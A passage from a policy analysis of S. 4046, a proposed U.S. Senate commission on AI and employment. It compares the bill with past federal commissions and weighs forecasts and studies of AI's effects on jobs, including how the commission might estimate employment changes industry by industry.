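| Automation | August 1964 to February 1966 (18 months) | None of 14 | General agreement, with written dissents | Few of its main proposals became law |
| Social Security | December 1981 to January 1983 (13 months) | 7 of 15 | 12 of 15 | Basis of a 1983 law |
| Federal debt | February to December 2010 (10 months) | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18, with 14 needed | Never went to Congress |
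| Cyberspace Solarium | August 2018 to March 2020 (19 months) | 4 of 14 | Majority rule | 25 recommendations in one law by January 2021 |
| S. 4046 | 13 months allowed | 4 of 14 | Majority rule | |

### The automation commission of 1964

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress is the closest precedent in subject. President Lyndon Johnson proposed it in March 1964 in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), warning of lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". *Public Law 88-444* (U.S. Congress, 1964) required the commission to describe the displacement likely over the next ten years, including the industries, occupations and places most at risk, and to recommend what government should do.

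All 14 members came from outside government, and the law reserved at least four seats for labour and management in equal numbers. Johnson's choices included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM made and sold them. Under a strict reading, the conflict-of-interest rule in S. 4046 would have barred him from serving.

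The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the fear that automation would make paid work obsolete. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the members wrote. They accepted that machines had displaced particular workers in particular places, but blamed the high general unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. They calculated that if output per hour rises by 3 per cent a year, the labour force grows by 1.5 per cent and average working hours fall by 0.5 per cent, the economy must grow by about 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 per cent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 per cent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965, although automation continued.

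The members still wanted the government to hire people who could not find other work and to guarantee a minimum family income. They also proposed 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match people with jobs, permanent help for families who had to move from declining areas, and a federal takeover of the employment offices that states ran with federal money.

Congress never adopted most of this. The United States still has no general guaranteed minimum income for families and no permanent guarantee of public jobs, and states still run the employment offices. Congress did pay for temporary public jobs in the 1970s, and in 1974 it created an insurer for private pensions, an idea the commission had wanted the government to study. By then many other people had pressed for these measures, so the commission probably deserves only a little of the credit.

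One likely reason for the weak response is that unemployment fell while the commission was at work. It was about 5 per cent when Johnson signed the law and 3.8 per cent when the report appeared, according to the Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, attributed the fall to tax cuts and other fiscal measures that began in early 1964, months before the commission existed. The members also disagreed about how alarmed to be. Five, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked a "tone of urgency", while two others thought it gave technology too little credit.

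The members were broadly right about the following decade, since automation did not make paid work scarce. But a sound analysis was not enough to get a guaranteed income through Congress. The new commission could face the same difficulty if employment holds up until 2028. If employment falls sharply, its proposals would have a better chance of passing, but help would come late for people who had already lost their jobs.

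### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The commission that the sponsors took as their model has a much better reputation. Like the one S. 4046 would create, it had four legislators, six people from outside government and four executive officials. Rounds knows that commission well, having chaired the August 2020 hearing at which its leaders presented their findings (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-458*).

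Their report had come out that March with 82 recommendations. In January 2021 Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the annual defence authorization act, which put 25 of the recommendations into law through 27 provisions. That count comes from the commission's own co-chairs, in *NDAA Enacts 25 Recommendations from the Bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2021). They thanked Rounds in particular for helping to secure the most important provision, which created a National Cyber Director in the White House. Other counts differ slightly. PubKGroup's *A Look Inside Congress' Biggest Cyber Bill Ever* gives 26 of 34 proposed measures, while FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025) gives 22 provisions. A table by the National Security Archive, which had no part in the commission, matches most of the same sections of the act to the commission's recommendations.

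Twenty-five recommendations in less than ten months is impressive, but many were small. About a dozen of the 27 provisions only called for an agency study, review or assessment. Another extended the life of the commission. None required Congress to raise a tax or pay a new benefit to millions of people.

The later record is more mixed. The commission's successor project, housed at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, publishes a yearly score. In the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) counted a recommendation as implemented if it appeared in an enacted law or an executive order, or if the government took "other definitive action". The share of the original 82 recommendations implemented rose from 22 per cent in 2021 to 48 per cent in 2024, then fell to 35 per cent in 2025. The Trump administration had cut staff and programmes that the commission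 had helped to create or strengthen, and closed a centre for intelligence on cyber threats. Montgomery had been the commission's executive director, so these scores are a self-assessment, though he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the decline.

FDD presents the Solarium commission as well above average, but its main comparison uses two different measures. It says the government had fully or partly implemented 58 per cent of the commission's recommendations within two years, and compares this with an average of 31 per cent for national security commissions that did not follow a crisis. The 31 per cent covers only recommendations that the government adopted in full. By that measure, the Solarium commission's two-year figure was 30.5 per cent, almost exactly average. Its share later rose well above that before falling back. The studies also may not count adoption in quite the same way.

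Congress ignored the commission's proposals to create a select committee on cybersecurity in each chamber and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Ma and Montgomery found "no appetite" for the committees, and the office was still closed. Senate Democrats are now discussing a select committee on AI and a revival of the office.

### Why the defence bill helped

Congress passes a defence authorization every year, so a proposal that gets into the bill has an excellent chance of becoming law. The Solarium commission prepared for this from the start, and its staff turned its recommendations into 54 legislative proposals that filled more than 250 pages. FCW (2020) reported that the commission's members themselves introduced dozens of amendments to the defence bill, and both chambers included some of them in their versions.

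The commissioners were well placed to do so. Representative Jim Langevin chaired a subcommittee of House Armed Services, and King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, where Montgomery had once been policy director. They were also lucky. Montgomery told FDD that the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying in 2020, so the commission's text was ready when legislators needed material for the bill.

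S. 4046 could not rely on the defence bill as much. The Armed Services committees are among the 12 committees from which the leaders could choose members, and a provision on robotics or on training for weapons manufacturers might fit easily into that bill. But Senate Finance and House Ways and Means would probably resist if the defence committees tried to legislate on unemployment insurance or taxes, and neither has an equivalent bill that passes every year.

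Cybersecurity was also an easier subject to agree on. Solarium staff recalled that few members arrived with fixed views and that Congress had no established camps on the issue. Views on AI and jobs may have looked just as unsettled a few years ago, but Kelly has since proposed taxes on large technology companies, and Trump's advisers have dismissed the fear of job losses. The parties have also had settled positions on unemployment benefits and corporate taxes for decades.

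### Commissions on taxes and benefits

Two economic commissions are therefore a better guide to the hardest part of the work. The National Commission on Social Security Reform, which Alan Greenspan led, began in December 1981, when the pension system was running short of money. The system's main trust fund would run out "possibly as early as August 1983", according to the official history published with the commission's 1983 report. The commission reported in January 1983, after 13 months, the same length of time S. 4046 would allow. Its package became the basis of the Social Security Amendments that Reagan signed that April.

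Much of the bargaining took place outside the commission. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Reform* says the commission met nine times during 1982 and agreed on the size of the problem but not on a solution. A small group, including Senators Bob Dole and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then negotiated with the White House, and 12 of the 15 members endorsed the result. An account in Mother Jones goes further and argues that the commission got the deal from the negotiators rather than producing it itself. It quotes the budget analyst Marc Goldwein as saying the commission was "all but dissolved" by the start of 1983.

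If that account is right, the commission mainly gave political cover to a bargain between Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House. Such cover could still help Warner and Rounds, because leaders may agree more easily to an unpopular tax if a bipartisan panel has recommended it. But the leaders have to want an agreement first. Reagan needed one before the pension cheques stopped, and neither Trump nor the Democratic leaders face such a deadline over AI.

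That date was partly a matter of law. The Tax Policy Center's *Myth and Reality of the Safety Net* calls the episode an "artificial crisis" because Congress could have paid the pensions from general taxation after the fund emptied. Politicians did not want to, since people believed they had paid for their own benefits. Congress could likewise create a deadline for AI policy, for example by passing a temporary increase in unemployment benefits that expires at the end of 2028. Members would have to decide by then whether to continue, change or end the increase.

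Without such pressure, a commission can fail to reach the agreement it needs, as the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform did. President Barack Obama created it by executive order in February 2010 to reduce the federal debt, and 14 of its 18 members had to agree before it could send a formal report to Congress. On 3 December, 11 voted for a plan to cut deficits by $4 trillion over ten years and seven voted against. Roll Call's *Fiscal Commission Fails to Advance Debt-Reduction Plan* (2010) reported that most of the senators on the panel supported the plan, but John Spratt was the only House member who did.

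Under the rules of S. 4046, the same vote would have been enough. The lower threshold would make it easier for the new commission to finish a report, but the House members who rejected the debt plan would still have rejected it. The political scientist William Galston still called the vote encouraging for future reform (Galston, Rauch and colleagues, in *Around the Halls*). Later, 64 senators asked Obama to support similar measures, but Congress never passed the plan.

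The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, from the same period, is an even closer match for the membership numbers in the Senate bill. It had ten voting members. The two majority leaders chose three each and the two minority leaders two each, which gave Democrats six seats and Republicans four. In an assessment published by the Hoover Institution in December 2010, a former commission director wrote that the inquiry was "essentially disintegrating" and that most of its members had refused to meet the legal deadline. All six Democratic appointees backed the final report in January 2011, and all four Republicans dissented. None of the ten was a sitting legislator, so replacing politicians with experts does not guarantee agreement either.

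### When commissions succeed

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has done the most systematic work on the subject. *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama 2011) analysed all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He tested whether commissions had more effect when they followed a crisis, were created by the executive branch, or had a narrow mandate. According to FDD's summary of his results, the most successful commissions were those the executive created in response to a crisis. The government implemented about half of their recommendations.

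S. 4046 fails all three tests because Congress would create the commission, no single event has forced the issue, and the bill lists 14 subjects. The Solarium commission had the same disadvantages, so they don't rule out success. Tama's averages may still be too optimistic for an economic commission. Tama (2011) points out in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that reforms of foreign policy or security agencies usually don't affect most Americans directly, whereas the debt commission's proposals threatened their standard of living and so provoked strong opposition. Changes to taxes and unemployment insurance would do the same.

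The evidence is mixed on whether sitting legislators help a commission succeed. Tama partly blames the debt commission's failure on its 12 members of Congress, who faced the usual partisan pressures. In Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, he wrote that the most effective commissions tend to consist of respected figures from both parties who no longer hold office. The Solarium staff, by contrast, thought that having subcommittee chairmen on their commission made "the big difference".

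Both can be true, because politicians in office find it harder to compromise but easier to turn a finished compromise into law. S. 4046 gives legislators four of the commission's ten voting seats, which is a reasonable attempt to get some of each advantage. Much would depend on which four the leaders picked. A member of Senate Finance and a member of Ways and Means could introduce the commission's proposals on taxes and unemployment insurance in the committees that would have to approve them. The bill would also allow the leaders to pick four legislators from Armed Services and Homeland Security, who would help much less.

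Drafted bill text is easier to arrange. The U.S. Senate text requires "legislative recommendations", which could be just a paragraph saying that Congress should modernise unemployment insurance. Drafting a bill would mean deciding how much a claimant receives, for how long, and who pays. That takes specialist staff, and the commission could afford only a small team for all its subjects. It would probably do better to write complete bills on a few subjects than to offer general advice on all 14.

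Congress could also guarantee a vote on the commission's proposals. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress occasionally gives a commission's proposals "fast track" treatment. The best-known case is the closure of military bases, where a commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it, so members could not remove only their own local base. S. 4046 has no such rule. A weaker version, such as a guaranteed committee vote within 90 days, would not force anyone to approve a tax, but it would stop committee chairs from ignoring the report.

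A neglected report can become useful later. In January 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil, and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the commission's main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security became law in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not have been created without the commission. A sudden rise in unemployment could likewise make a neglected report on AI and jobs useful, if its proposals were still suitable by then.

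### A final report in 2028

Even if the bill became law in March 2027, the commission would have to start promptly to deliver its final report by 1 April 2028, and commissions often start more slowly than their founders intend. Johnson signed the automation law in August 1964 but did not name the members until December, and the Senate approved them at the end of January. S. 4046 needs no Senate approval and gives the leaders 45 days to appoint members. But Tama thinks Congress's slowness in appointing members is one reason its commissions have achieved less than presidential ones. Montgomery told FDD that "a shocking number of commissions" take 12 to 18 months to do what they should finish in the first two. A delay that long would take up nearly all the time S. 4046 allows.

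Legislation would come later still. Congress took about three months to pass the Social Security package, just under ten to pass the first Solarium measures and 22 to create the Department of Homeland Security. At those speeds, counting from 1 April 2028, a law would pass in July 2028, January 2029 or February 2030. Only the first date falls before the end of the Congress that would receive the report. In the other two cases, members would have to reintroduce the proposals after the presidential election.

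Some current forecasts suggest that AI will change enormously before then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) presents revised estimates from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If they are right, AI could change greatly between the start of the commission's work and its report.

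The update relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at a single laboratory, and one small group's forecast would not normally decide a legislative timetable. But forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

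The commission would take much of its advice from experts. If the pattern Todd found continued, their consensus would err on the slow side. Listening more to company leaders would mean relying more on people with a financial interest in the answer.

Forecasts of AI's capabilities, however, do not show how quickly employers will change their staffing. Only 17 per cent of businesses reported using AI in late 2025, and Rinehart's comparison with electricity suggests that it could spread slowly.

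The automation commission collected some of the best early evidence on how quickly new technology reaches the market and spreads. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for the commission and found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. Most firms then took longer still to adopt the product. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations, including diesel locomotives and continuous mining machines, in four industries. He found that it took between 1 and 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy the first firm to introduce an innovation.

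The middle of Mansfield's range is eight years. If businesses took that long to adopt the chatbots that appeared in late 2022, half would be using them by about 2030, and a report in 2028 would still be useful. At the fast end of the range, the report would be late. AI should spread faster than mining machines did, since a firm can buy it online and use it on computers it already owns. Revenue supports this view. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. We can't tell from revenue whether customers are replacing staff, hiring more or only trying the technology out.

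Waiting also does more harm with some policies than with others. A new system of adult education would take years to build under any timetable, and mistakes in its design would last, so a careful report may be worth a year's delay. But people who have just lost their jobs need emergency income at once.

### What the interim report could do

The interim report would be due on 1 October 2027. The bill requires it to include certain estimates, but the commission could also add legislative recommendations if a majority voted for them. The defence bill usually passes in December, so a few simple measures might become law as part of it that year.

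The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, worked this way. None of its 15 members sat in Congress. It took about two and a half years to publish its final report, in March 2021. But it published several sets of recommendations during 2020, and Congress put some of them into the defence act that passed at the start of 2021.

The Warner–Rounds commission would have only about five months to prepare its interim report. It could reasonably use that time for proposals that need little new research, such as directing the Labor Department to test whether states could raise unemployment benefits quickly in an emergency, or adding questions on AI to an existing survey. For harder proposals, the members could publish draft text and invite criticism from employers, unions and state officials, which would reduce surprises in April.

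No one would have to act on the interim report, and even the four departments would not have to respond to it. It would also be a poor place to decide quickly on taxes, because members would have to settle the most divisive subject first, after knowing each other for five months. If they rushed a vote, the commission could lose the agreement that is supposed to be its main advantage.

Congress could shorten the delay more effectively by continuing to legislate while the commission worked, as it has often done. The tax cut that helped bring down unemployment in the 1960s came before the automation commission, and Congress passed its main bank reform in July 2010, six months before the financial crisis inquiry reported. The defence act that adopted the Solarium recommendations also contained 50 other cybersecurity provisions from congressional committees and members, according to the Office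 of Senator Angus King.

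## Can AI's effect on jobs be estimated industry by industry?

Under the U.S. Senate text, the commission would have to estimate how AI adoption will change employment, 5 and 10 years ahead, in every industry with a six-digit NAICS code. These estimates would go in its interim report, due seven months after enactment. The commission would also have to state its confidence in the figures, which would probably influence its comments on federal revenue in the same report.

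There are 1,012 such industries. The Census Bureau (2024) reports that the 2017 edition of the classification had 1,057 six-digit codes, and the Small Business Administration's *Small Business Size Standards* (2022) reports that the 2022 revision replaced 156 of them with 111 new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Introduces NAICS 2022 Industry Coding* gives a total of 1,030 because the bureau includes some codes of its own. With two dates for each industry, the commission would have to publish more than 2,000 estimates.

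The government also proposes to merge or split 48 industries on the list in 2027, according to *Take Action*, an appeal from USWCC, a group that represents women-owned businesses. Some industries in the commission's report might therefore no longer be separate categories in 2032, when people could first check the estimates.

### From occupations to industries

A NAICS code describes what a workplace produces. Researchers usually measure exposure to AI by occupation, because an occupation is roughly a list of tasks, and they can assess whether AI could do each task or speed it up.

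The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, introduced in August 2026, sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The bureau combined five outside measures. Three estimate what AI could do, two of them based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two draw on what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the top group, including web developers and customer service representatives.

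These categories rank occupations against one another, and the bureau warns that they do not forecast employment, pay or adoption. They also become outdated quickly. The three measures of what AI could do are based on technology from mid-2023 or earlier, which would be more than four years old if the interim report came out in October 2027.

To get from occupations to industries, the commission could find out how many people in each occupation an industry employs, estimate how many of those jobs AI will displace, and add any jobs that come from growing demand:

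*change in jobs = growth from demand − current jobs × Σ (occupation's share of jobs × its displacement rate)*

The displacement rate is the share of an occupation's jobs that AI will have displaced by the target date, and Σ means adding up the results for all the industry's occupations.

This example uses invented figures for contact centres (code 561422). Suppose the industry has 100,000 jobs, 60 per cent of its staff are agents who handle calls, and AI displaces only agents. If AI displaces 30 per cent of the agents, the industry loses 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 18,000 jobs, gains 5,000 from growing demand and ends with 87,000. If AI displaces 10 per cent, the industry loses 6,000, gains the same 5,000 and ends with 99,000.

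| | 10% of agents displaced | 30% of agents displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs displaced | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Jobs added by demand | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Jobs remaining | 99,000 | 87,000 |
| Change due to AI, if AI caused the extra demand | −1,000 | −13,000 |
| Change due to AI, if something else did | −6,000 | −18,000 |

The last two rows matter because the bill calls for estimates only of changes "due to the adoption of artificial intelligence". The 5,000 extra jobs would belong in the estimate if AI made calls cheaper and clients bought more of them, but not if demand grew only because the population did. The commission would therefore have to predict both how much demand would grow and why.

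The displacement rate is the hardest part to estimate, because it requires forecasting both how widely employers will adopt AI and what they will do afterwards. A rate of 30 per cent could mean that 60 per cent of agents work for companies that adopt AI, and that these companies cut half of their agents' jobs. If only 20 per cent of agents worked for such companies and the cuts were equally deep, the rate would be 10 per cent, even though the agents' exposure would be the same.

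Even the current staffing of many industries is uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of occupations and wages gives figures for most four-digit industry groups but only for selected six-digit industries, according to its *Technical Notes for May 2024 OEWS Estimates*. In the bureau's May 2023 table, contact centres are part of "business support services", a group with 750,760 jobs. These included 53,020 telemarketers, but also 46,260 bill collectors and 16,200 medical transcriptionists, many of whom presumably worked outside contact centres. The commission could ask the bureau for unpublished detail, subject to the confidentiality rules.

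An industry estimate would also miss most of the people who do this kind of work. Code 561422 covers call centres that serve outside clients or other parts of the same company, according to HigherGov's *561422*. A customer service representative in an ordinary bank branch counts as a bank employee. The country had about 2.7 million customer service representatives in 2024, judging by figures in the Daily Herald. The whole business support group had only 282,850 workers in the broader category of clerks that includes these representatives, so it employed at most about a tenth of the country's representatives. If AI displaced 10 per cent of customer service representatives everywhere, most of the losses would be spread across banks, insurers, shops and hundreds of other industries, and could be too small to notice in each one.

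### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes its projections

The commission could build on the work of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects employment ten years ahead and updates its projections every year. The bureau first projects the labour force and the economy as a whole. It then projects each industry's output and employment, and finally divides each industry's jobs among occupations. The results cover about 800 occupations and 300 industries, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. The bill asks the commission to cover more than three times as many industries as the bureau does.

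Two of the bureau's assumptions would be a problem in a study of AI. One is that the economy will have full employment in the target year, meaning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. If AI displaced a million clerks, the method would project more jobs elsewhere rather than higher unemployment. A commission that used this method unchanged could not project mass unemployment, even if AI were going to cause it.

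The other assumption is that technology and productivity will advance at about their historical pace. The technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) says the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than that. The bureau could assume faster productivity growth, but if growth sped up equally in every industry, the employment figures would not change, because output and productivity would rise together. To show AI's effect on each industry, the bureau would need data on how much more productive AI will make it, which it does not have. The bureau considers guesses about this "highly speculative", yet the commission would have to make them for every industry within months.

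The bureau adjusts its projections for particular occupations when it finds convincing evidence that a technology will affect them. In its latest projections, total employment grows from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Office and administrative jobs fall by 752,100, or 4 per cent, partly because of AI. Computer and mathematical jobs rise by 7.3 per cent, and the industry that includes data centres adds 120,400 jobs. These figures describe what would happen if the bureau's assumptions held, so they are not really a forecast.

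### How accurate earlier projections were

In 2014 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected wage and salary employment outside farming to grow by 0.6 per cent a year for a decade, but it grew by 1.3 per cent. The bureau's *Industry Projections Evaluation* found that the bureau had correctly predicted whether major sectors would grow or shrink 69 per cent of the time. The bureau's estimate of employment in 2024 was wrong by more than 7 per cent for nine of the 16 sectors. Its estimate for wholesale trade was almost exact, but in transport and warehousing it expected 4.8 million jobs and there were 6.7 million, presumably in part because of online shopping. In mining it expected 924,000 jobs and there were 586,000.

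An error of 7 per cent would hide the 1 per cent fall in total employment in the milder contact centre case. Estimates for six-digit industries would probably be even less accurate, because errors in small industries partly cancel out when the bureau combines those industries into a sector.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics did better on the direction of change in occupations. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that it had correctly projected growth or decline for 86 per cent of the major groups. But for detailed occupations, its total error was only about 7 per cent smaller than if it had assumed that every occupation would keep its share of jobs. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that the bureau has historically underestimated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Employment of data scientists, for example, grew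 by 553 per cent when the bureau had projected 23 per cent.

Some independent studies of automation have seemed far too alarming. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from other researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702. Total employment grew by about 13 per cent between 2014 and 2024. That growth does not strictly refute their estimate, which was of what computers could do and so is closer to exposure than to displacement. But many readers took the 47 per cent figure as a forecast of job losses, and they could easily misread the commission's estimates in the same way.

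### The payroll evidence on young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares how employment in each has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

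They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The more exposed group was therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the less exposed group. This gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

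The gap came from weaker hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. When they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, young people's employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points. The difference stayed at 18 points when they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but fell to 9 when they controlled for the share of workers with a college education. When they controlled for interest rates, education and remote work together, it was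 8 points and no longer statistically significant.

The effect of the education control is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, who are more likely to work in exposed jobs. But AI may do the most damage in graduate jobs because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. If so, the control removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

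The sample is not typical of the country either. It includes only firms that survived the whole period, most of them fairly large, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

These results offer limited support for Warner's warning about graduate unemployment. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The data count jobs rather than people looking for work, and they include workers without degrees, so they don't measure graduate unemployment directly, but they show nothing like a rise to 30 per cent.

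### Call centres and other office work

Official statistics also show losses in some exposed occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) looked at 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI, which together account for about 10 million jobs. Total employment in these occupations fell 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose 0.8 per cent. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent.

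Employment in the American contact centre industry fell too, by about 6 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to Vertical IQ's *Telemarketing Bureaus*, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But the industry also faces tighter rules on marketing calls, and companies can move call centres abroad, so national figures alone do not show how much of the decline is due to AI.

### Studies that find little or no effect

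Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared changes in the mix of US occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with changes in earlier periods, including the spread of the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the internet's early years, but the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole.

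Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had more direct information about who used AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either by the end of 2024, and their estimates ruled out average effects of more than about 1 per cent.

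### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different things. A fall in hiring takes time to show up in total employment. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year to replace those who leave, and now hires only 85, its hiring has fallen by 15 per cent but its headcount by 1.5 per cent, and the drop would not appear in data on layoffs.

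Averages can hide a loss among young workers in the same way. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample. The fall in exposed occupations reduced their employment by about 6 per cent before growth elsewhere offset most of the loss. That 6 per cent is less than 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample. The Yale Budget Lab's measure covers workers of all ages, so it could easily miss a change of that size. The estimates S. 4046 requires could miss it too, because they would give one total for each industry, not separate figures by age.

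The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people in more exposed jobs with young people in less exposed ones. Employment in the less exposed group had risen, and that growth accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two groups. The Danish researchers could compare people who used AI with people who did not, rather than relying on exposure. This comparison can also mislead, because growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, and a firm that never adopts it may still lose customers to one that does.

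Interest rates also complicate the estimates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs discouraged hiring, especially at technology companies that had expanded quickly during the pandemic. A simple comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT would partly measure the effect of those increases. The American payroll study deals with this fairly well. The gap remained after the researchers excluded technology firms and adjusted for interest rates, and it kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The researchers are less able to rule out other causes, because exposed and less exposed occupations were already following somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

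The Danish data end in 2024 and the Yale data in 2025, so neither provides much evidence about the more capable AI systems that employers could buy in 2026.

The studies indicate that large job losses across the whole economy by mid-2026 are very unlikely, but that something has probably reduced entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, at least in the United States and Britain. AI is a plausible cause. The losses are concentrated where people use it to automate tasks, which is good circumstantial evidence, but no study has yet shown how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

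### Can an employer say that AI caused a layoff?

Some of the bills before Congress would instead ask employers why they cut jobs, but even an honest employer may have no single answer. Suppose a contact centre company with 1,000 agents loses a client responsible for 20 per cent of its calls, and in the same month installs an AI system that answers 25 per cent of the remaining calls. It now needs 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 600 agents, and dismisses 400.

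If the company counts the lost client first, the client accounts for 200 of the dismissals and AI for the other 200. If it counts AI first, AI would have removed 250 of the original 1,000 jobs, and the client accounts for the other 150 dismissals. Because both calculations are correct, the company could truthfully say that AI was a substantial cause of the layoffs, but not that AI caused a particular number of them, unless the government chose a counting rule for everyone.

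Some job losses would never appear in such reports. If a rival used AI to offer lower prices and took the company's clients, the company would lay off agents without having adopted AI, and it could truthfully report no job losses from its own use of AI. A company might also stop hiring because it expected to install AI the following year, and it is unclear whether that would count as a change due to adoption.

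Companies can also deliberately understate or overstate AI's effect on jobs. Warner says executives play it down, but an executive whose sales have collapsed may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger, so the commission could not correct for them with a simple adjustment.

Employers' accounts are most useful when little else has changed. If a hospital closes its transcription department after software takes over the work, and doctors are dictating as much as before, the cause is clear. The commission could use its subpoena power to find such cases. When managers propose buying an AI system, they may state how many jobs they expect it to eliminate, which would be better evidence than a press release written after the layoffs.

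### An estimate the commission could defend

Five months would be too short to build a new model of a thousand industries, so the commission would do better to adapt the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. The bureau plans to publish projections for 2026 to 2036 in 2027. If they came out in late August, as the bureau's 2026 release did, they would be ready about five weeks before the interim report was due. The commission could prepare its method using the current projections and then update the results.

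Those figures would show what might happen if technology advanced at its historical pace. The commission could then apply low, middle and high displacement rates to the most exposed occupations and publish the range. With the invented contact centre figures, the range would be 87,000 to 99,000 jobs. If the commission published its displacement and demand assumptions separately, readers could replace either with their own. In the high case, it would have to drop the assumption of full employment, which implies that every displaced worker finds a new job.

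The bill requires the commission to cover small industries too. Where staffing figures exist only for a larger group of industries, the commission could apply the same percentage change to every industry in the group and label the result as a group estimate. Contact centres and debt collectors, for example, would then have the same figure. This would satisfy the bill, and readers would know that the commission had not studied each industry separately.

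The required statement of confidence should vary too. For customer service work, the commission could have moderate confidence that employment would be lower in 2032 than it would have been without AI, because the occupation is among the most exposed and official statistics already show a decline, but only low confidence in the size of the fall. For most other industries, even the direction is uncertain, because AI may create demand as well as displace workers. The ten-year estimates would deserve low confidence in almost every industry.

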